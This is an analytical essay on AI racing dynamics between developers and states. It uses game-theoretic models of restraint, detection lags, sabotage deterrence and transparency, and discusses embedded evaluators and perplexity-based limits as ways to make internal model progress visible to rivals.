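A state that has fallen behind a rival could try to destroy the rival's lead instead of catching up. Fudenberg and Koh cite Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) and the AI Futures Project (2026), who outline how threats to sabotage or destroy a rival's data centres might sustain cooperation between the United States and China. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", by analogy with mutual assured destruction in nuclear deterrence.

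In the game with a lasting lead, sabotage that lowers A's later payoff by d per round changes the minimum discount factor for restraint to 2/(4 − k + d). When k is 2, B can't deter A by racing alone. If B can also sabotage A and d is 1, restraint becomes possible at a discount factor of about 0.67 or higher. Sabotage could therefore deter racing even when a hidden lead would survive every other punishment.

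Threatening to attack a rival's AI project works only if the attacker finds out about the project in time. It has to know where the work is happening and tell a dangerous project from an ordinary one, which it can't do from the size of a data centre. A state that waits for proof of a dangerous internal model might act too late, but acting on computing capacity alone would require it to threaten nearly every large data centre its rival owns.

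Supporters of deterrence can reply that states have intelligence services, which can recruit a developer's staff, intercept its messages and break into its computer systems. States may therefore learn how a rival is using an internal model when no competing company could, which is a good reason to expect shorter detection lags between states. However, intelligence services still can't report an acceleration that the developer itself has not yet noticed.

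Another objection is that an attack on a data centre may leave the rival's most valuable assets intact, since its researchers would still know their methods and copies of the model may exist elsewhere. Sabotage would still slow the rival down, because AI research needs a great deal of computing power. An attack may therefore stop a lead from growing without removing it. That could be enough to restore deterrence if the lead then faded, but not if the rival had already gained a permanent advantage.

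The threat may also lack credibility, since bombing a data centre could start a war. A covert cyberattack is less dangerous, and the target might mistake it for a technical fault. An attack that nobody recognises can still deter, because the target needs only to expect sabotage before it decides to race. A state could announce that it would sabotage projects that race, and then do so secretly. It would still have to convince a rival that had never seen the threat carried out.

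Internal models could change the balance between attack and defence as well. A model as good at finding software flaws as Mythos Preview could help its owner secure its data centres before a rival knew the model existed, but the same kind of model would also help an attacker. Each side's estimate of whether sabotage would work therefore depends on hidden capabilities, and a state might race because it overestimated its defences.

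False alarms are a more serious problem for sabotage than for racing. Two developers that start racing because of a mistaken report can slow down again after a few rounds, but a state that destroys a data centre by mistake can't undo the damage, and its victim may retaliate. To avoid such mistakes, states would need stronger evidence before they attacked, but waiting for it would give a secret project more time to finish. The threat of sabotage also gives states a reason to hide, disperse and harden their projects, which would make that evidence harder to get.

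## Whether more transparency always helps restraint

Secrecy lets a developer race without its rivals noticing, but it also hurts a developer that wants to stop. Its rivals might stop in return if they knew, but from outside a stop can look like any other gap between releases. If they keep racing because they don't know, the developer that stopped loses ground without making anyone much safer.

In several formal models, rivals take greater risks when they know more about each other, even though more information should help with both problems. The kind of information differs between these models. It can concern a developer's capability (how strong its AI models are), its conduct (whether it is racing, pacing or stopped) or its intentions (what it would do if the others held back).

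### Stopping when rivals can see it

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh study two firms that advance at the same fixed speed until each chooses to stop permanently. Profits and disaster work much as in their model of racing and pacing, and the hazard rate λ may again rise as the technology advances. But here the danger comes from developing the technology rather than using it, so it ends once both firms have stopped, and they continue to earn from what they have built.

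Suppose first that each firm sees immediately when the other stops. A firm whose rival has stopped can raise its profits by continuing, but it also risks losing them all. It should continue while the percentage gain is larger than the hazard of that loss. Fudenberg and Koh define a ceiling, τ^R, as the first moment when, for two firms that are level, the hazard is at least as large as the percentage gain.

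The technology does not go past the ceiling in any equilibrium (Proposition 1). A firm that stops at the ceiling knows that its rival will see it stop and want to stop too, so it can end the race by stopping. It prefers this to racing on, even if its rival would stand still.

There is also a floor, the point at which a firm would stop if its rival had never developed anything. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, where better technology lowers the firms' costs, the floor is 0.51 and the ceiling 0.59 in units of development time. Competition there leads firms to develop the technology at most 15 per cent further than a firm with no serious rival would. Two firms that could act as one would still stop before the ceiling, because each firm's progress cuts into the other's profits.

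### When news of a stop travels slowly

Now suppose a firm learns that its rival has stopped only after a random delay. News arrives at rate ω, so the average delay is 1/ω. The news is never false, but a firm that has heard nothing can't tell whether its rival is still racing or has stopped and the news hasn't arrived yet.

In a simple case, a firm's profits are exp(a × own technology − b × rival's technology), and the hazard λ is constant and at least as large as a. The ceiling is then zero, so firms that could see each other would stop immediately.

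If both race for ever, their profits grow at rate a − b until disaster strikes. With a discount rate of r, and measured in years of current profit, this is worth

V_R = 1/(r + λ − a + b).

If one firm stops first, its profits shrink at rate b while its rival races on, and disaster is still possible. When the rival finds out, it stops too, and the first firm keeps what is left of its profits for ever. Stopping first is worth

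V_S = (r + ω)/[r(r + ω + λ + b)].

Setting V_S at least equal to V_R and cancelling the common terms gives

ω ≥ ra/(λ + b − a).

When news is slower than this, racing forever is an equilibrium. If A expects B to race until B learns that A has stopped, A does better to race too, and the same is true for B. Disaster is then certain eventually, although both firms would be better off if they stopped together. Proposition 7 proves the same result for more general profits and hazards. Stopping together is also an equilibrium, so slow news makes an endless race possible but not inevitable. That race could not happen if the firms saw each other's stops immediately.

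Suppose r = 0.1, a = 0.2, b = 0.1 and λ = 0.3, with time in years. The slowest acceptable rate is then 0.02/0.2 = 0.1 per year, which means an average lag of ten years.

| Average time before the rival learns of a stop | Value of stopping first | Value of racing for ever |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 8.4 | 3.3 |
| 1 year | 7.3 | 3.3 |
| 5 years | 4.3 | 3.3 |
| 10 years | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 20 years | 2.7 | 3.3 |
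| Never | 2.0 | 3.3 |

These numbers narrowly miss another condition in the paper, that r be greater than a − b. Raising b to 0.15 meets it and lengthens the critical lag to 12.5 years. The critical lag is only two years if a is 0.1, b is 0.01 and λ is 0.11, because the danger barely exceeds the gain from developing and the firms do each other little harm by racing.

Even two years is far longer than the weeks or months developers have usually kept models internal. If rivals learned of a stop as quickly as they learn of a new model, the delay would probably not trap them in a race. But they may never learn of a stop, because the only evidence of it is a lack of new models, whereas a developer racing in secret reveals itself when it releases a strong one.

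Suppose that news of a stop takes a year on average if it arrives at all. In the example, stopping first is worth 7.3 if the news will arrive and 2.0 if it won't, compared with 3.3 from racing. A developer should stop only if it thinks there is at least a 25 per cent chance that its rival will find out and respond. Announcing the stop helps only if the rival believes the announcement.

### Waiting for the other to go first

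When news travels fast enough, the race ends in every equilibrium, but each firm would still prefer to stop second. The second firm to stop has slightly better technology because it keeps developing until it learns that the first has stopped. Both may therefore keep developing past the ceiling, each hoping that the other will stop first.

With an average lag of one month and the numbers above, stopping second is worth about 0.24 years of current profit more than stopping first. Each year that both firms keep racing costs each of them about two years of current profit, so after about six weeks a firm has lost more by holding out than it could gain by stopping second. Halving the lag roughly halves that gain, which gives the firms less reason to wait.

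Proposition 8 shows more generally that, if news is fast enough, the expected overshoot past the ceiling is at most of order 1/ω in every equilibrium, so it shrinks towards zero as detection improves. This bound is loose at ordinary speeds. In this example, it allows an expected overshoot of up to 1.7 years when the average lag is a month and up to about three months when it is a week.

### When developers doubt each other

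So far, each firm has been sure that its rival would stop in return. Fudenberg and Koh next suppose that either firm might be a type that never stops, whatever the other does. Trust here is the probability that a rival is willing to stop.

A willing firm can stop first and count on the news reaching its rival, or two willing firms can stop on a date that each expects the other to keep. With low trust, neither works, and every equilibrium is a race to disaster. With medium trust, two willing firms can stop together, but neither would stop first, and racing for ever is also an equilibrium. With high trust, a willing firm would stop first. Two willing firms may still race for ever, but the chance of this falls with the square of the odds that a rival is willing. If those odds are ten times the minimum needed for a firm to stop first, the chance is at most 1 per cent.

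Faster detection gives a firm more reason to stop first, because a rival that is willing to stop will follow sooner. But if the firms are expected to stop on a set date, faster detection also makes each more inclined to wait and see whether the other has really stopped.

In the paper's own example, r is 0.1, a is 0.5, b is 0.25 and λ is 1. Suppose each firm sees an 8.3 per cent chance that the other is willing to stop. When the date for stopping arrives, A considers waiting. If B is unwilling, A gains 0.44 by not stopping alone. If B has stopped, A needlessly prolongs the danger until it finds out, and loses 5.4 if detection takes three units of time on average, or 3.1 if it takes one. Weighted by probability, the gain from waiting is 0.40, and the loss is 0.44 with slow detection or 0.26 with faster detection. A therefore stops when detection is slow and waits when it is faster. B reasons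 the same way, so with faster detection neither firm stops.

| Average detection lag | Trust needed to stop together | Trust needed to go first | Outcome with trust of 8.3 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7.5% | 23.8% | Stopping together or racing for ever |
| 2 | 8.7% | 17.4% | Racing for ever |
| 1 | 12.2% | 11.1% | Racing for ever |
| 0.25 | 28.6% | 6.3% | Going first is worthwhile |

As detection improves, firms with this much trust can no longer stop together once the average lag falls below about 2.3 units. They become willing to stop first only when it falls below about 0.56. Between those values, every equilibrium is a race to disaster. Even in the last row, the formula's upper limit on the chance that two willing firms race for ever is 56 per cent. No firm with trust below 4.7 per cent will stop first, however fast detection becomes.

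The required trust is so low because the danger is so high. If anyone keeps developing, disaster arrives after one unit of time on average. In the earlier, milder example with a one-year lag, going first requires trust of 25 per cent, which is also the minimum chance that a rival will learn of a stop. The two figures match because, to a developer that has stopped, a willing rival that never hears about it is no better than one that would never stop.

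The harm from faster detection depends heavily on stops being permanent. A developer that could restart would lose much less by keeping to the date, because it could resume when it found that its rival had not stopped. Faster detection would then limit its losses, provided the developer could detect continued racing as well as a stop. Real developers can resume training, so a moderate improvement in detection is probably less dangerous for them than for the firms in the model. Fudenberg and Koh point out that the ceiling no longer applies if firms can restart. The threat to resume could support an earlier stop, or it could sustain racing beyond the ceiling. In their other model, where firms can change speed at any time, they find that hidden capability makes pacing harder.

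The assumption that danger ends when development stops also matters. Fudenberg and Koh show that if existing models stayed dangerous, a firm's decision whether to stop would depend on how fast the risk was growing relative to its level. A high but constant risk could not stop the race. Raising the background risk could even prolong it, because the firms would have less future profit to protect.

### Knowing how strong a rival is

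*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), the best-known warning about too much information, concerns information about capability. It models a race between teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team is assigned a random capability between 0 and μ, then chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, so a weaker team can overtake a stronger one by choosing less safety. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams.

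When every team knows every other team's capability, the leading team takes only as much risk as it needs to stay ahead of the second. Its safety level is its lead divided by e, the level of enmity between teams, up to a maximum of 1. With full enmity (e = 1) and a lead of 0.2, its safety level is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80 per cent. A team that knows only its own capability can't tell whether a rival is close behind, so it takes large risks only if its own capability is low.

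The table applies the paper's formulas to two teams. A higher μ means that capability counts for more relative to cutting corners.

| Enmity (e) | Importance of capability (μ) | No team knows any capability, even its own | Each knows only its own | Everybody knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

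Complete ignorance is always the safest of the three, but developers can hardly avoid knowing their own abilities. The realistic comparison is between the last two columns, where the ranking varies. Sharing information lowers the chance of disaster in the third row, where both enmity and the importance of capability are low.

In this model, the highest score always wins, however small the lead. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) relaxes that assumption for a race between two states. The chance of winning depends on the lead in performance multiplied by a number m, which measures how decisive a lead is. A state with a lead of 0.5 wins 62 per cent of the time when m is 1 and 95 per cent when m is 6.

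When states learn each other's capabilities, those that are far apart compete less, while those that are close cut corners to win. If luck matters a lot, cutting corners adds little to a state's chance of winning, so the first effect dominates and public knowledge makes the race safer. In the example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, public knowledge is more dangerous only when m is above 6. Even then, the added danger can be slight. As m grows without limit, their model gives the same results as Armstrong and colleagues' formulas, which put the risk in this example at about 49 per cent whether or not the states know each other's capability.

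AI development may become more decisive as it proceeds. Emery-Xu and colleagues give the atomic bomb as a precedent. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed ranged from 1 pound to 44 tons, and scientists in several countries were still publishing important results. By 1942, the United States could accurately forecast how much longer a bomb would take, and it was spending heavily to build one. If AI follows the same path, revealing capability would be safest early and riskiest when developers think they are close to finishing.

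Tacit restraint relies on rivals being able to reward caution and punish recklessness later, but in both models they choose their safety levels only once. The models therefore show how information changes the risks rivals take when nothing restrains them, but not whether it helps them restrain each other. Armstrong and colleagues themselves note that secrecy can make it harder to build trust and reach agreements.

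### Cartels that kept their members in the dark

More information can also do harm in repeated games, which do include rewards and punishments. Some price-fixing cartels deliberately hid their members' sales from each other. In the isostatic graphite cartel, the firms passed around a calculator and each secretly added its own sales, so everyone saw only the total. This is puzzling if, as Stigler argued, information helps cartels catch cheats.

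*Maintaining Privacy in Cartels* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2018) argues that better information helps a cartel detect cheating and adjust its prices to market conditions, but also helps each firm plan a more profitable way to cheat. In the paper's model, each firm has a home market that it can supply more cheaply than the other firms can. The firms agree to stay out of each other's markets, and demand in each market varies over time.

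A firm that breaks the agreement by selling in another firm's market wants to undercut the local firm by as little as possible. If it can see past prices and sales abroad, it can predict what each local firm will charge. Otherwise it has to guess, and it will charge less than it needed to in some markets or fail to win the sale in others. In one of Sugaya and Wolitzky's examples, there are ten firms, supplying a foreign market costs 1 per unit, and demand in each market is either low (3) or high (4). If demand has a 90 per cent chance of staying the same from one period to the next, then by their formulas the most a firm can gain by invading the other markets is 10.4 when it sees only total sales and 12.7 when it sees everything. Transparency raises the gain from cheating by about a fifth in this example, so the firms need more patience to keep to the agreement.

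Bidders for contracts can use the same tactic. *The Value of Privacy in Cartels*, by Kawai, Nakabayashi and Ortner, studies a bidding ring that hid the planned winning bid from the designated losers when it was worried about defection. A loser who wanted to undercut the winner could not tell how low to bid.

AI developers could face a similar problem with reserves. In the earlier example, A held back if it saw at least a 15 per cent chance that its rival had a strong unreleased model. Suppose half of all developers have one. A always holds back if it can't tell whether its rival does, but if all reserves are public, it races against rivals that have none. Disclosure would make restraint fail half the time, without helping A tell whether its rival was cheating.

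Sugaya and Wolitzky's main result depends on an assumption that fits the cartels they model much better than it fits AI developers. Each firm always notices when another enters its home market, so extra information adds nothing to detection and can only help a firm that cheats. A developer that races in secret may go unnoticed for months. When Sugaya and Wolitzky make entry harder to detect, they find that an intermediate level of transparency can be best. They also restate a standard result for the opposite case, in which everyone sees the same signals, knows the market conditions, and acts only on those signals. More precise signals can then never reduce the profits that a cartel can sustain, because the firms could always agree to respond as if the signals were less precise. Nobody can hold a firm to such an agreement when information is private.

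### Capability, conduct and intentions

The warnings from Armstrong and colleagues and from Emery-Xu and colleagues concern information about capability. Neither model includes information about whether a rival is keeping to an understanding, so neither gives a reason to hide conduct.

*Racing to Ruin* examines transparency about conduct, specifically how quickly firms learn that another firm has stopped. Faster news makes stopping safer when the firms trust each other enough, except when they trust each other just enough to stop together but not enough to stop first.

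Sugaya and Wolitzky's result also concerns conduct, but there the harm comes from what conduct reveals about market conditions. A firm already knows that its rivals have stayed out of its market. If it also learns what they charge in their home markets, it can see where cheating would be most profitable. Similarly, an AI developer might learn that a rival had kept to its pace, which supports restraint, and also that the rival had no reserve to retaliate with, which may undermine restraint.

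*Racing to Ruin* models trust as a belief about intentions. In that model, revealing intentions truthfully would not make disaster more likely. Two firms willing to stop would learn that they could rely on each other. A willing firm that learned its rival would never stop would keep racing, but the danger would have remained anyway because of the rival. Such revelations are hard to make credible, because a developer that plans to race gains by claiming it would stop.

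Developers can't separate these kinds of information completely. Capability builds up from past progress, so a rival that knows a developer's starting point and its speed since then can work out roughly how strong its models are. But developers can still reveal more of one kind than another. If rivals get confirmation that a developer has stayed below an agreed speed, they learn what they need to know about its conduct without learning how close behind they are or how strongly it could retaliate.

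### Whether disclosure spurs rivals on

A developer might object that revealing a strong internal model would only make its rivals work harder. The Soviet launch of Sputnik, the first satellite, in October 1957 had this effect on the United States. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, the United States had underestimated Soviet progress, and President Eisenhower did not make speed a priority until after the launch. The first American satellite followed within four months of Sputnik.

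Disclosure can also help rivals directly. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) acknowledges that details of how a company uses its internal models could expose its working methods to competitors. States have broader worries about sharing with rivals. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) lists the fears that cooperation could advance dangerous capabilities everywhere or help the other side more.

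Whether news of a strong model spurs a rival to speed up depends partly on what the rival already believed. Sputnik alarmed the United States because Americans had thought the Soviet Union was further behind. Rivals can also overestimate each other, in which case learning the truth should calm them. American fear of a German atomic bomb helped to start the Manhattan Project, and Einstein later said that he would have done nothing to support the bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one.

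Boasts make overestimates more likely. In 1957, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev declared that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". The US Air Force already believed it was far behind, and the United States built up its own missiles quickly. By 1961 it had 40 long-range missiles and had learned that the Soviet Union had only four. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that the United States might not have responded so riskily if the Soviet leaders had backed up their claims. But the Soviet Union had no lead to prove, and an honest count in 1957 might instead have slowed the American build-up by revealing Soviet weakness.

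The size of the gap between developers also matters. In the model in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, if the state that is behind is not very capable, or the two states are only moderately hostile, it does not use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. News of a large lead could then discourage a rival. But the leading AI developers are close together, so the objection is strongest where tacit restraint would be most useful.

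A leader can also make restraint more attractive to a rival that has just learned it is behind. *The IAEA Solution* analyses a pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The pact can hold without outside enforcement, but when the rewards of being ahead are high, it works only for certain sizes of the gap between them.

Developers can also share sensitive information with only some recipients. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) suggests that companies could give sensitive commercial information to the government at little risk, if the government keeps it secure. Participants in the workshop described in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) favoured sharing general findings widely and keeping detailed ones for trusted technical bodies. Sharing this way would reduce the risk of helping competitors. But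 a rival can't respond to evidence it never sees, so a confidential report supports tacit restraint only if the recipient can tell other developers whether the company that submitted it is racing.

Secrecy sometimes prevents a race. South Africa began to pursue nuclear weapons in 1971, assembled its first in 1979 and had built five more by 1990. Emery-Xu and colleagues count this as a race avoided, because other countries did not realise how far the programme had advanced and did not respond by building their own weapons. But South Africa had not held back. It avoided a race because nobody knew there was anything to punish, and a developer that wants to race in secret has the same opportunity if it keeps its model internal.

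## Ways to make internal capability visible

Rivals usually can't examine a model closely until its developer releases it, which can be months after the developer started using it. Several schemes could give them information sooner. To support tacit restraint, a scheme should shorten the detection lag and make racing easier to distinguish from steady work. It should also give every rival the same evidence, because private evidence is hard to act on, and it should reveal a developer's conduct as well as the strength of its models. Most of the schemes exist mainly to check that models are safe, and they can do that well while giving rivals little information.

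### Evaluators inside the company

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed a three-step plan. First, each frontier company would host a team of embedded evaluators, who would check that it kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its training process and its finished models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Second, companies in democratic countries would coordinate on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step, and Amodei asked governments to require it of other companies.

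On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it was giving six people from METR almost the same access to its internal tools as its own risk assessment team, along with company hardware and a place to work. The Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026) adds that Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis.

Evaluators with this access could learn most of what rivals want to know, including what staff use an internal model for and how soon its successor will be ready. They could also confirm that a developer had stopped a training run, which outsiders can rarely see.

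Amodei's idea of pacing is looser than the one in Fudenberg and Koh's model. He says it means taking enough time to align and safeguard models and letting outsiders confirm this, not halting training. An evaluator could therefore honestly give a good report to a company that was moving very fast with excellent safeguards. Rivals would learn that the company had kept its promises, but they would need a separate statement about its speed.

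In Fudenberg and Koh's model, committing to reveal internal progress helps only if both firms do it. In the earlier example, with a hazard of 0.75 and a lag of 0.5, pacing is worth 0.4 and a secret race 0.418. If A alone reveals its progress immediately, A has no reason to race, because B would respond at once and A would get only 0.364. But B can still race in secret for 0.418. Pacing survives only if each firm would learn about the other's progress within L*, the longest tolerable lag.

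*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) describes how good practices have spread from Anthropic to its competitors. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a particular practice, Amodei asks the recruit to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that after a few such messages, those companies become much more interested in the practice. This may work for embedded evaluators too, but a developer that intends to race has more to lose from them than from most practices, so the developers that rivals most need to see inside have the strongest reason to refuse.

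The November essay therefore proposes legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing. By then, according to Amodei, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence had also advocated industry-wide steps such as embedded evaluators.

Voluntary evaluators can be useful even though a company can expel them, because rivals would notice the expulsion. A developer that was about to race would have a stronger motive to expel its evaluators than one that was holding back, so an expulsion could serve as a public warning. Evaluators need to be free to publish any change in their access, because the warning would be less informative if a company could quietly narrow that access instead.

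### What METR found and what it could publish

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best test so far of what evaluators with this kind of access can tell outsiders. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff and ran from 12 August to 29 October. METR held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. It took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

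The table shows how fast METR thought Anthropic's models were improving, compared with their pace from March 2024 to October 2025. The first row is an overall judgement about well-specified tasks, and the others are based on Anthropic's capability index.

| Basis of the estimate | Pace relative to the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Overall judgement | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised METR |
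| Main analysis of the index | 1.9 (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range across other ways of analysing it | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 |

METR offered two explanations for the lower figure in the last row. Earlier scores for Anthropic's models may have been too low, or Anthropic may tune its models to standard tests less than other developers do.

The scores of unreleased models do not fit the claim that Mythos was a single jump and that the pace had not otherwise changed. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that someone who looked only at released models could make that claim. Adding recent unreleased models also raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9.

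Whether the estimate of 1.9 is precise enough depends on how much acceleration rivals would tolerate. METR's main analysis would point clearly to racing if their threshold were one and a half times the old pace, but would be inconclusive if it were twice the old pace. METR also guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration, so Anthropic could have exceeded either threshold without hiring more people or deciding to go faster. The figures do not measure how quickly safety work was advancing, which rivals would need to know to tell whether Anthropic was pacing.

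METR published its findings twelve weeks after its work began and one week after it ended. In the 5-3-1-0 game, a twelve-week lag is short enough to sustain restraint between developers that value next year's profits at least a twentieth as much as this year's. Permanent evaluators could report sooner.

METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that publishing it could speed up other developers. METR kept the right to say when its findings depended on redacted material, and it listed important evidence that it could and could not discuss. According to Mowshowitz, the redacted material included METR's analysis of the bottlenecks that might slow further acceleration. A rival would badly want that analysis, because a lead that is about to be slowed by a bottleneck is much less threatening than one that will keep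 growing.

Evidence that only an evaluator has seen can still help a rival if the evaluator is free to publish a clear verdict. Suppose an evaluator with full access can tell racing from pacing 95 per cent of the time. Its verdict then has a likelihood ratio of 19, even if it releases none of the data. A rival that had put the chance of racing at 20 per cent would raise it to 83 per cent after a verdict of racing. The verdict would also be a public signal, because everyone would hear it at the same time.

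A vague verdict loses most of this information. Suppose the evaluator can say only that racing is "plausible", and would say so in 80 per cent of cases where the developer was racing and 40 per cent of cases where it was not. The ratio falls to 2, and the rival's estimate rises only to 33 per cent. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) gave a verdict of this kind, finding it plausible that Anthropic's July models had crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR was vague because it was uncertain, as were Anthropic's own researchers, so a franker report would not have solved the problem.

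Some of the vagueness in the August risk report came from editing. The public version put the acceleration below a factor of 2. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2, and that Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low but considered a true figure above 2 plausible. Both versions gave the same estimate, but the private one would have worried a rival more.

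Mowshowitz supports a proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which would give legislators the full evidence. Rivals would still have to rely on what legislators chose to tell them. A single evaluator inside every frontier developer could do more for tacit restraint. It could compare their records and announce that all of them had kept to a given pace, like the neutral mediator in Sugaya and Wolitzky's analysis. But it would also know every developer's secrets, so each would have to trust it not to leak them.

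### A common scale for pretraining

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, proposes a measure that developers could publish themselves. The measure comes from pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each position, the model gives every possible next token a probability. Its loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so the loss is also called log-perplexity.

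Suppose a model gives the correct tokens in a two-token text probabilities of 1/2 and 1/4. Its loss is (0.69 + 1.39)/2 = 1.04, and its perplexity is about 2.8. Its average uncertainty is the same as for a choice among 2.8 equally likely tokens. A better model has a lower perplexity.

OpenAI tests its models on its own code, which it keeps out of their training data so that they can't have memorised it. The table gives the main scores from Pachocki's essay, as listed in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The last column converts each score into the typical (geometric mean) probability that the model assigns to the correct token, assuming OpenAI uses natural logarithms.

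| Model or level | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 37 per cent |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 40 per cent |
| Model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | About 0.76 | 47 per cent |
| Where Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | About 50 per cent |

Pachocki wants developers to adopt common limits "based on perplexity and other measurements". They would not cross a limit until they reached a particular milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to the current method of reading a model's written reasoning. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, notes that Pachocki does not say where the first limit should be or when it should take effect.

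Perplexity is especially useful for detecting a secret race because a developer can calculate it as soon as pretraining ends, before the further training, testing and safeguards that precede a release. A series of dated scores would also show how fast the developer was progressing.

OpenAI's scores suggest that its progress has sped up sharply. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a METR analysis (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. A developer at 0.76 would reach 0.70 in less than five months at the newer rate, compared with almost three years at the older one.

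The same acceleration means that a given detection lag hides more progress. Six months of hidden work lowered the score by 0.01 at the old rate and lowers it by 0.08 at the new rate, which is the difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

These rates depend on release dates, because Cotra, Denain and Cunningham plotted each score against its model's release date. If OpenAI shortened the wait before release in 2026, part of the apparent acceleration reflects that shorter wait rather than faster research. Rivals would learn more from the dates pretraining ended.

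Anthropic replied within two weeks. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss curve and welcomed work on shared measures. His charts revealed three unreleased models, dated August, September and November, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on the post. The November model scored well above Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest public model, on the company's capability index. Kaplan's post appeared on 4 December, so rivals learned about the November model within about five weeks of its date, but about the August model only after more than three months.

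Anthropic published the curve voluntarily, and its decision resembles the conditional behaviour that tacit restraint depends on. OpenAI disclosed something that Pachocki admits gives competitors a clearer picture of its position, and Anthropic responded with a similar disclosure. But disclosing progress is easier than limiting it, and both companies published scores that made them look strong.

### Scores that rivals cannot compare

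The two curves have different units because each company tests its models on its own data. Readers can compare the shapes of the curves but not their heights, as Faisal (2026) explains in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*. Rivals can see whether each developer has sped up, which matters most for tacit restraint, but they can't apply one numerical limit to both.

Developers' losses per token differ partly because they divide text differently. Davidmanheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its loss per token. Suppose two models predict a passage with the same total loss of 800. One divides the passage into 1,000 tokens and has a loss per token of 0.80. The other divides it into 1,300 tokens and has a loss per token of 0.62. Under a common limit of 0.70, the second developer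 would have to stop while the first could continue, although their models were equally good.

Dividing the total loss by the number of characters would remove this problem. Developers would still need to use the same test text, and each could cheat if it knew the text. A developer could train on the text to lower its score and impress investors or, if it was close to a limit, raise its score by testing a deliberately weakened version of its model.

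An embedded evaluator could prevent much of this by testing every internal model on a secret text and announcing only whether the developer was below the limit. Rivals would not learn exactly how strong the developer's models were, which would avoid some of the harms of transparency.

OpenAI's scores have their own measurement problems. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for GPT-4o dividing text differently from GPT-4. He also says OpenAI admits its test set is small. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve could be an artefact of measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts it.

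### Progress after pretraining

A more serious objection is that perplexity does not reflect anything that happens after pretraining. Developers then use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, to teach it to solve problems and write code. Kaplan says a complete system for pacing would have to make up for this and other drawbacks of loss.

OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both have a loss of about 0.904 but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's capability index, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). Mowshowitz equated Model 2's lead of 1.5 points on the index with about a month of progress. At that rate, o1 is about ten months ahead of GPT-4o, and a limit on perplexity would not have detected any of that difference.

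It would also have missed most of OpenAI's progress over a much longer period. Mowshowitz finds little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later and was far more capable.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tried to measure how much progress would continue under a limit on perplexity. He compared downloadable reasoning models whose underlying pretrained models had the same perplexity. These still improved in capability 52 per cent as fast as the best downloadable models, with a 95 per cent interval of 35 to 75 per cent. If the same were true of the leading developers, such a limit could at most halve the speed of progress.

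Ivanov doubts that the figure transfers directly, especially because developers would respond to a limit by putting more effort into methods it doesn't cover. Kaplan likewise warns that a limit on pretraining alone would lead developers to do more reinforcement learning, which "may be a more dangerous path".

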